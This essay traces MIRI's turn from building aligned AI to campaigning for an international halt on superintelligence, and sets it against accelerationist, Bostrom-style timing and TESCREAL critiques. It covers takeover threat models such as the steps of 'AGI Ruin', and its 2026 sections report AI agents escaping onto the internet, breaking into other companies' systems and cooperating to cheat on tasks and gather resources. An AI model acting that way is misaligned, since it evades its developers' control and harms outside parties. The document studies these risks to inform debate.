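
By 2017 MIRI had given up on making its first AI the guardian of humanity's long-term future. In a fundraising post that November, it proposed that a careful project build an AI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger, and then leave people time to think. MIRI's researchers called ending the danger in this way a "pivotal act". The act had to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, so Yudkowsky had in practice abandoned his old principle of Nonsuppression several years before he asked governments for a ban.

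MIRI also began a new line of research in 2017. Most AI developers used gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors and produces a system that nobody fully understands. MIRI looked for a different way to build AI that would let people understand its thinking. From 2018 it kept most of this work secret, partly because the results might help others build dangerous systems.

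In December 2020, Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the theory, or the difficulty of the subject. He added that they had been moving too slowly for a field "working under a deadline". MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year.

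Outsiders can't determine what went wrong either, because they can't see the work. During MIRI's 2025 public fundraiser, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and said that such secrecy was a poor strategy for raising money from the public. The failure is strong evidence that this group could not find a safer foundation for AI in three years, but much weaker evidence that nobody could.

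Soares added that losing faith in his own approach had not made him more hopeful about anyone else's. By late 2021, Yudkowsky considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

### *Death with Dignity* and *AGI Ruin*

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to survive, so people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds from one in a million to two in a million adds as much dignity as doubling them from one in four to one in two. This gives people a reason to keep working when success seems hopeless. He also warned them against abandoning ordinary ethics in desperation. He labelled the post an April Fool's joke but seemed to mean most of it. A reader of MIRI's later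 strategy update called it needlessly confusing, though not dishonest.

In June he gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than forty points. The core of the argument is roughly this:

1. An AI much more capable than people could kill everyone, and would probably do so unless its builders had given it the right goals.
2. Once one company can build such an AI, others will soon be able to. A single careful group therefore can't protect the world by holding back.
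3. Somebody must carry out a pivotal act to stop the rest, and an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak to do it.
4. The builders must therefore get a dangerous AI right on the first serious try, because a failure leaves nobody to make a second.
5. Training an AI to behave well in safe conditions doesn't determine what it will want in dangerous ones. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception.
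6. Nobody can read a neural network well enough to check what it wants.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by studying its failures, and Yudkowsky denied that they could do so here. His claim assumes a fairly sharp line between systems whose failures people can survive and systems whose failures they can't. If the line is blurred, and somewhat weaker systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones, people can learn a good deal before they build a system whose failure they couldn't survive.

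The second and third steps also leave out governments. If states could stop everyone from building the AI, nobody would need another AI to stop them. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless to expect states to do this.

### The turn to governments

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he called in *TIME* for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to track every advanced chip sold, and to be willing to destroy a data centre in another country by airstrike if it broke the moratorium. He later added that he was describing how states should enforce an agreement, not calling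 for individuals to use violence.

Twenty years earlier he had told Bill Hibbard that officials couldn't tell a safe AI from a dangerous one by looking at its design. Under the moratorium, which would ban all large training runs, they would only have to count chips.

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a change of strategy in the MIRI mission update. MIRI would put policy first and public communication second, in support of it, and would probably give research a lower priority than either. He gave these reasons:

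- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. This suggested that developers might need few further discoveries, or none, to build an AI that could destroy the world. In a staff poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate for human-level AI was nine years away.
- Research on alignment, meaning ways to give AI the goals its builders intend, had made little progress compared with what was needed.
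- Politicians and the public had responded more sensibly than MIRI expected. The *TIME* article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

Until then, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. Bourgon still thought the new policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt quickly.

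Some people close to MIRI disagreed. The update includes a dissent from a colleague who thought MIRI was better at research than politics and should aim its arguments at laboratories and scientific advisers. A commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work.

MIRI's language became blunter over the year. In May, its communications strategy said the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the research.

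### The book and the treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it has three parts: an explanation of why AI is dangerous, a story of how a disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally, claiming that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

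The book's argument is close to that of *AGI Ruin*, but the remedy has changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky still described what an AI would have to do to save the world. In the book, he and Soares ask governments to put all powerful chips under international supervision and ban research into more efficient AI methods. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips for anyone outside that supervision.

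MIRI's researchers turned this into a draft treaty two months later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed halting dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI applications they already have. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10^22. Owners would have to register any group of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100.

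An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, though a training run might use only 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban. Someone cheating with a cluster small enough to escape registration would therefore need years, unless better algorithms reduced the computation required.

MIRI also opposes the alternative in which all countries ban private projects and run a single one together. I. J. Good had wanted something like this in 1962, with one machine under the United Nations. According to MIRI (2025), such a project would most likely kill everyone too. Centralising the work would remove the race between developers, but the remaining team still wouldn't know how to give a superintelligence good goals.

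By late 2026 this campaign had more support. In September, bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In an autumn post, MIRI pointed to a series of rogue AI incidents and to calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. It also kept a memo of statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures showing interest in global AI governance, since a treaty without China would be of little use. A government gives up nothing by making such statements, so they are better evidence that China would negotiate than that it would accept inspectors.

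For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in a post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They described AI agents at OpenAI that had escaped onto the internet, broken into other companies' systems, and cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents make it harder to argue that developers can easily contain their systems or that training gives models only the goals their makers intended. But people survived the failures and are studying them, which also fits the expectation that failures would provide useful warnings.

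MIRI's cinema campaign, "Do Not Accept", followed in November. Bourgon said the public had never agreed to the risks. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user welcomed the effort but complained that the video tells viewers extinction would be bad, which most people already believed, without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill anyone.

### What became of the case for Nonsuppression

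In 2000 Yudkowsky had given four reasons why nobody should suppress another group's technology. One was that a ban in the western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. Edwin Evans had said much the same of nanotechnology in 1999. MIRI has a fairly good answer to this argument. It wants a worldwide agreement, and the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

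But the answer weakens over time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a legal run of 10^24 operations could do what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now, which is more than the estimate for GPT-4. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to stop research that leads towards superintelligence. An idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, so the old objection about outlaws still applies to that part of the treaty.

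Yudkowsky had also argued that if people who fear different technologies sabotage one another, less far-sighted groups will end up in charge. He assumed that a far-sighted group could do better. He now thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, so a halt wouldn't stop anyone who would have succeeded.

Governments would have to believe this too. Suppose a country expects to gain G from building superintelligence if all goes well and to lose L if it ends in extinction, and it puts the probability of extinction at q. Building is worthwhile for that country if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which means q is less than G/(G + L). If extinction is nine times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 10%, so a government that puts the risk at 5% will want to build and one that puts it at 20% will not. A treaty would need little enforcement if every government in it accepted MIRI's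 estimate, but it would need inspections and penalties if some doubted it.

His third reason was that fear spreads, so a law against one technology would grow to cover others. He seems to have decided that the danger from AI outweighs that risk. In *TIME* he said he might exempt AI trained only for biology, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. The old worry was reasonable, though. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update wanted humanity to "rationally stagnate our technology" and accept that nobody will live more than a century. Another thought superintelligence should wait at least a hundred years, if it is built at all. People like this would help MIRI get its treaty but oppose nearly everything the Singularitarians had hoped for.

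The fourth reason was that people can't trust themselves to know which technologies to stop. This objection still stands, and Yudkowsky's own history supports it. If a government had believed his nanotechnology forecast and banned the field in 2000, it would have done so to prevent a war that was not coming. His best reply is that people can end an unnecessary halt but can't undo extinction. That reply works only if they do end the halt. MIRI wants it to last until humanity's understanding "has drastically changed", and Bourgon admitted that regulators might find it hard to tell when that had happened.

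### The future they still want

MIRI still hopes for a transhuman future. In the 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the early Singularitarians about the order of events. They think that people should not try to align a superintelligence at their present level of intelligence, and that they should first become more intelligent, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and then solve the problem.

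This brings Yudkowsky back to enhancement, which he preferred in 1996 and dropped only because he thought nanotechnology would arrive first. If a treaty removes that deadline, it also removes his objection. Wei Dai, another veteran of the Extropians list, had since 2004 opposed the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. He wanted to delay AI and produce more people of exceptional ability.

The main argument for this route is that an enhanced human starts with human values, so nobody has to specify them. Soares also thinks it would be easier to tell whether this route was working, since regulators can judge whether a copy of a brain works but can't easily judge whether a new kind of mind is safe.

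Several readers of the update were unconvinced. One thought that even a very kind person could wipe out everyone else by accident after running as a superintelligence for what felt like millions of years. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead. Vinge had raised the same worry about enhanced humans, and in 2005 he proposed a similar remedy. Brain scanning is also nowhere near good enough for uploading, and breeding for intelligence by selecting embryos would take generations. The plan therefore needs a halt lasting decades, far longer than a pause.

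### Whether the old forecasts count against the new ones

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022) that people in effective altruism were giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight. He listed dramatic forecasts that had failed or looked doubtful. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity, had thought his own small team might build a transhuman AI by about 2010, and had been confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly in one place without needing much computing power. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had not picked the examples at random and that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the first ones.

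A commenter on the MIRI communications strategy made a similar case more harshly, accusing Yudkowsky of mocking neural networks, playing down the importance of computing power, and misrepresenting Hans Moravec, who had done better at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving the race with nanotechnology. Outcomes with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so we can infer little about his judgement from that miss alone. The similarities between the early forecasts and the present one matter more. In each, a new technology arrives soon and kills nearly everyone by default, and the reasoning goes well beyond the experimental evidence. His errors about neural networks and computing power are also directly relevant, because they concern how people would build AI.

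Yudkowsky's corrections are some reason to trust him. He described his mistakes in detail in 2008, long before he had critics with large audiences, and gave up the belief on which he had founded his institute. MIRI told its donors in 2020 that its main research had failed. Someone who wanted only to protect a reputation or an income would have done neither. Admitting an error, though, makes a person more trustworthy mainly on the subject of that error. Yudkowsky stopped believing that great intelligence would be good, but he still believed in a sudden takeoff and still stated extreme probabilities.

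A reader can discount Yudkowsky's estimate heavily and still be worried. Suppose someone sees only a one in four chance that his judgement on this is sound, in which case the risk is 95%, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%. The overall risk is then about 31%. His track record is a good reason not to adopt his number, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

### Critics who also expect serious danger

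Some critics of the book think the risk is large but far from certain. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, took AI risk seriously in her review but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defended the sudden takeoff their argument depends on. If AI improves gradually, people can test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. William MacAskill made a similar objection. He added that an AI with slightly wrong goals need not be a catastrophe, and that developers have far more control over training than evolution had over humans.

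These objections apply to the fourth and fifth steps of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, and events since 2022 give them some support. AI has passed human ability unevenly and over several years, so developers have been able to study many imperfect systems. Yudkowsky can answer that nobody has yet practised the last transition, from systems people can switch off to systems they can't.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, went further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They faulted the book for offering stories instead of evidence that could prove it wrong. The complaint is fair if Yudkowsky treats misbehaving models as support for his view and well-behaved ones as irrelevant. He taught on his blog in 2007 that if one result would raise your confidence, the opposite result must lower it. He can hold that good behaviour in weak systems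 is only slight evidence of safety, but then bad behaviour in them can't be overwhelming evidence of doom unless it would be very unlikely if his view were wrong.

The case for a halt depends less on near-certainty that AI will kill everyone than the argument over the book's title suggests. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At today's population and death rate, waiting a year saves more of the people now alive than going ahead would if it raises the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.8% of its present value, much the same result as in 2000. That is about 0.04 percentage points for someone who puts that chance at 5%, 0.4 points at Irving's 50%, and 0.7 points for an optimist at 90%.

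All of these are small improvements, so people with very different estimates of the risk could support a halt for the same reason. But they would have to agree that researchers could make that much progress during the halt. MIRI's own experience is discouraging, since it worked on the problem from 2013 to 2020 without solving it. Anyone who thinks researchers learn about safety mainly by studying increasingly capable systems will expect little progress from a year in which nobody may build them.

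## Those who still want the Singularity soon

While MIRI campaigned for a halt, other people from the same circle still wanted superintelligence soon. Some had argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in the 1990s. Others arrived much later, with money and computing power that the early Singularitarians never had.

### Kurzweil and the merger

Ray Kurzweil has barely changed his forecast. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. His main evidence is again the exponential rise in the amount of computing a dollar buys. He expects tiny machines in the bloodstream to start connecting people's brains to outside computers in the 2030s, and thinks this will multiply human intelligence about a millionfold by 2045.

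Merging with AI would remove the need to choose a superintelligence's goals only if people kept pace with the AI, and so far they haven't. AI has advanced roughly on his schedule, but the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, in 2024, got 1,024 electrodes. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons.

Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". He thought that limit was too vague, that anyone who paused would fall behind those who didn't, and that medicine and other fields would lose too much.

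### Goertzel's mind children

Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, published in October 2025, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He recalls that Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company, Webmind, in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Around the same time, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, the programming language Yudkowsky was designing for his own AI.

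As in 2010, Goertzel accepts that AGI might kill everyone but objects to the claim that it almost certainly will. He says developers will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random. He grants that a brilliant mind could in theory have a stupid goal, but argues that in practice intelligence and values develop together. As evidence, he says that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do.

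Mammals are a poor guide to AI. They raise their young and many live in groups, so natural selection favoured compassion for reasons that don't apply to a machine. Goertzel also points out that developers can influence the values of language models through training, but this supports Bostrom's view more than his own. If training can give the same network better or worse values, those values depend on the trainers and don't follow from the network's intelligence.

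Goertzel therefore has good reason to care who trains AGI. He wants his project, SingularityNET, to run AI on a network that no single company owns. He thinks an AGI that thousands or millions of people help to build and govern is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals, much as open-source software is often safer because many people can inspect it. He fears that campaigns against AGI will drive the work underground or leave it to a small elite. He also worries that in the years before superintelligence, automation could destroy jobs faster than poor countries can support the people who lose them.

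Openness helps if the main danger is a selfish owner, but it increases the risk if a single system can do irreparable harm, because it lets more people build one. If 100 independent projects each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Goertzel wants people to work together on AGI, but he can't stop them from taking public code and working alone.

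A reader commented that the book's claim covers only AI built with methods like today's. Goertzel doubts that language models can become AGI, and is building a different system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be capable of reflection and moral agency. If companies reach superintelligence with language models first, Hyperon's design won't make their systems safer. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, John Clark (2025), another veteran of the 1990s mailing list, agreed with nearly everything in Goertzel's reply.

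### More's proactionary principle

Max More's case against a pause goes back to a summit that the Extropy Institute held in 2004. Supporters of the precautionary principle want people who introduce a risky technology to show that it is safe. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More started instead from the claim that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He wanted anyone who proposes a restriction to account for the losses it would cause, including the benefits people would never get, and to keep the restriction in proportion to the danger. On this view, a pause on AI would also harm people, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives.

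The principle doesn't rule out a pause, though. If AI had an even chance of killing everyone, stopping it could well be proportionate. More's opposition to a pause therefore depends on his thinking that the danger is smaller. His old forecast of a Surge instead of a Singularity gives him a reason to think so, because people can correct their mistakes along the way if change is gradual. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More debating AI again, while other participants stressed the existential risk of not building it.

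### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on Twitter. The best known, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and many of whose members worry about AI. The founders' argument starts from physics:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that are better at capturing and using energy.
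2. Life, intelligence and markets are all examples of this.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with more intelligence and greater use of energy.
4. People should join in and speed the process up.

The first step draws on a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, and other physicists may dispute how widely it applies. Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow, because a physical tendency isn't a reason to help it along, any more than gravity is a reason to push things off shelves. Verdon and his co-author also wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. By their standard, a superintelligence that covered the galaxy in Bostrom's park benches would be a success if it used enough energy. In 1998 Yudkowsky was also ready to side with the machines against humanity, but only because he expected them to discover what was right.

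Many supporters think technology is good for people. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder". This is the argument from delay that Yudkowsky made in 2000, but Andreessen doesn't weigh those deaths against the chance that AI kills everyone.

### Altman's gentle version

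In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had already started. He expected it to feel gradual because people quickly get used to each new wonder. He described several processes that reinforce each other: AI helps researchers build better AI, its earnings pay for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots and data centres. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it.

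Fortune (2025) reported that people argued fiercely on social media over Altman's claim that AI had begun to improve itself, but added that new research might support the claim. Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. The gentleness so far is evidence about systems that people can still correct. Altman announced the takeoff before anyone had completed the first step of his plan.

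His view of regulation has changed. In 2023 he proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

### Wood's third way

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, calls himself a singularitarian but wants strong public control of AI. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking*, objected to an essay in which More seemed to offer only a choice between stopping advanced AI out of fear and hurrying to get its benefits. In his book *The Singularity Principles* (2022), Wood had proposed 21 rules for steering dangerous technologies, including rejecting systems that nobody can understand and halting development if developers don't keep to the rules.

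To enforce the last of these, somebody must be able to stop every important developer, so Wood needs much the same "off switch" as MIRI. Unlike MIRI, he would let development continue as long as it met his conditions. The rule against opaque systems, if applied strictly, might stop today's neural networks too.

These positions keep different parts of the original programme:

| | Still holds | Rejects or has changed |
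|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Sooner is better; no suppression; benefits for everyone | Expects smooth growth and a merger with people, without a sudden takeoff |
| Goertzel | Sooner is better; no suppression; benefits for everyone; intelligence tends to bring good values | Wants a very large number of people to build AGI, instead of a small group |
| More | Sooner is better, with care; no suppression | Doubts that self-improvement will be sudden |
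| Effective accelerationists | Fast self-improvement; sooner is better; no suppression | Treat the growth of intelligence as good even if people don't benefit |
| Altman | Fast self-improvement; sooner is better; benefits for everyone | Relies on a huge company; thinks good values have to be built in |
| Wood | Fast self-improvement is possible; benefits for everyone | Rejects haste and nonsuppression |

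### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom made the most detailed recent case for moving quickly. In 2003, he had argued that safety matters far more than speed if future generations count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asked what would be best for people who are already alive. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it.

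He first compared launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, x would have to be below 33%.

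Bostrom then let people wait while researchers made AI safer. His model has four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch now.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance.

The expected remaining years of life for a launch at time t are then:

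E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on LessWrong includes these waiting times:

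| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom printed 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a reader who recalculated the table found that it should be about 31.4. Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits are at intermediate speeds, for people who start with a high risk.

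Bostrom also tried other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each later year, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on giving full weight to years many centuries away. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%. When he added a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life, the best wait was 8.4 years for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people would then launch with a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

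His practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished AGI to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. After AGI arrives, research removes 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year. The risk falls by less than a quarter in the first five years, then by nearly half of what remains in the next sixteen months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If people could skip the first five years, they should, and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

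Bostrom said that none of this supports a particular policy by itself. He listed many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, a temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. He preferred that the leading developer pause and use up some of its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. In 2026 the leaders were at most months apart, so such a pause might be short.

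### The old argument with better arithmetic

Like Bostrom's, Yudkowsky's argument from 2000 counted the 150,000 people who die each day and left out future generations. But Yudkowsky thought waiting would leave humanity with the same options, so he saw no reason to wait. Bostrom assumed safety research would improve the odds, so he often found that waiting several years was best. Bostrom's deadline was also more reliable, because people were certain to age, whereas the nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky feared never came.

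But Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. Most deaths come late in life, so when people have an average of 40 years left, fewer than one in 40 die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. With a death rate of 0.76%, 10% yearly progress and a starting risk of 20%, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes about eleven years instead of eight months. The wait would be slightly shorter because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

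In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whom Bostrom had influenced for years, objected to the whole approach. He wrote that most people would be appalled to hear that a longer life was worth a high risk of killing everyone, and that the calculation ignored his own concern for future generations. He thought developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and noted that Bostrom didn't mention consent. He also thought Bostrom could use his disclaimer about policy to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that AI companies would welcome.

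Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying that he would not defend this standpoint as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more complicated moral view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called indifference to future people "sociopathic" and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about all the people who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

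A reader tested how much this matters in the case where Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make it likelier that future generations exist, the wait becomes eleven years and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life. A small concern for the future therefore changes the answer as much as correcting the death rate does.

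The same reader noticed that the 97% limit would also allow killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he had shown only what increases average life expectancy, without claiming that it was acceptable, and that fairness might count against such a lottery. Others asked what would happen if only the rich got the treatments. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would hardly rise, and almost no risk would be worth taking. The case for haste therefore depends on everyone benefiting, as the early Singularitarians promised.

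The model also depends on r, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagined a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI near 1% and to delay development by at most a year. On Gan's figures, the final AI would be 57 times too dangerous without further research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if a company used all its computing power for safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay the regulator has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

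Gan studied a plan that reverses Bostrom's order. Under the plan, a company does safety research first and then follows its original development path, which takes a smaller share of its computers because the company has many more by then. At the lowest research productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for development at full speed on Gan's main assumptions. These numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they show only how the trade-off works.

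Bostrom put the pause late because researchers learn most from the finished system. Gan agreed that research done later in development may achieve more, but a late pause can't undo a disaster that happens during development. Bostrom did consider that AI might make the world more dangerous before launch. When he doubled the ordinary death rate for that period, the best pause often became shorter. But his examples, such as new bioweapons and war, don't include an AI that escapes its developers' control before launch, as some agents did in 2026.

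### TESCREAL

Some critics reject the hope behind all these views. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the race to build AGI grew out of a "TESCREAL bundle" of seven ideologies. The initials stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, which Goertzel has promoted, is a vision of humanity merging with technology and spreading through space. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority.

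Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also pointed to the people, institutions and funders that the seven groups share. They argued that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from harm that AI companies already do, for example to badly paid workers. They thought nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do, and they wanted developers to build AI for well-defined tasks instead.

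The last argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on the history. Yudkowsky also thinks tests can't show that a superintelligence is safe. The history is weaker evidence about what people believe now. Max More wanted individuals to change themselves by choice, which is very different from the state deciding who may have children. The comparison is stronger for plans to breed more intelligent people by selecting embryos, a route to enhancement that people close to MIRI have discussed.

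Ozy Brennan replied in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle", published in *Asterisk*, that the label treats people who disagree about important things as though they shared one ideology. Wood makes the same point more generally in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, comparing such reasoning to concluding that all Christians reject evolution because some do.

The history of the Singularitarians partly supports both sides. Most of the people involved thought that technology could take humanity far beyond its present limits and that this would be good, and many met through the same mailing list. They also influenced the AI companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But the prospect of enormous profits would also attract people to these companies, including people who had never heard of the Extropians.

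People who hope for a Singularity have not agreed on how to pursue it. In 1998 Bostrom denied that intelligence brings good values, and Hanson and More doubted the sudden takeoff. Goertzel and the Singularity Institute split over whether building AGI was reckless. By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted an international ban, while accelerationists opposed almost any restraint. Gebru and Torres put the two camps in the same bundle because both believe that AGI will decide humanity's future. They describe that belief fairly, but the grouping doesn't show whether a given member wants to build AGI next year or make it illegal.

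The science writer Adam Becker made a broader attack in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He called the shared belief an ideology of technological salvation, in which every problem has a technical solution, growth never ends, and people escape death. He argued that this gives billionaires an excuse for their power, and that the promised future ignores physics and biology. Exponential trends do end. If humanity's energy use kept growing tenfold every century, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. That rules out endless growth in the solar system, but a Singularity this century would need only a small part of that growth. To show that it can't happen, Becker would have to show that machine intelligence has a limit close to the human level, and nobody has found one.
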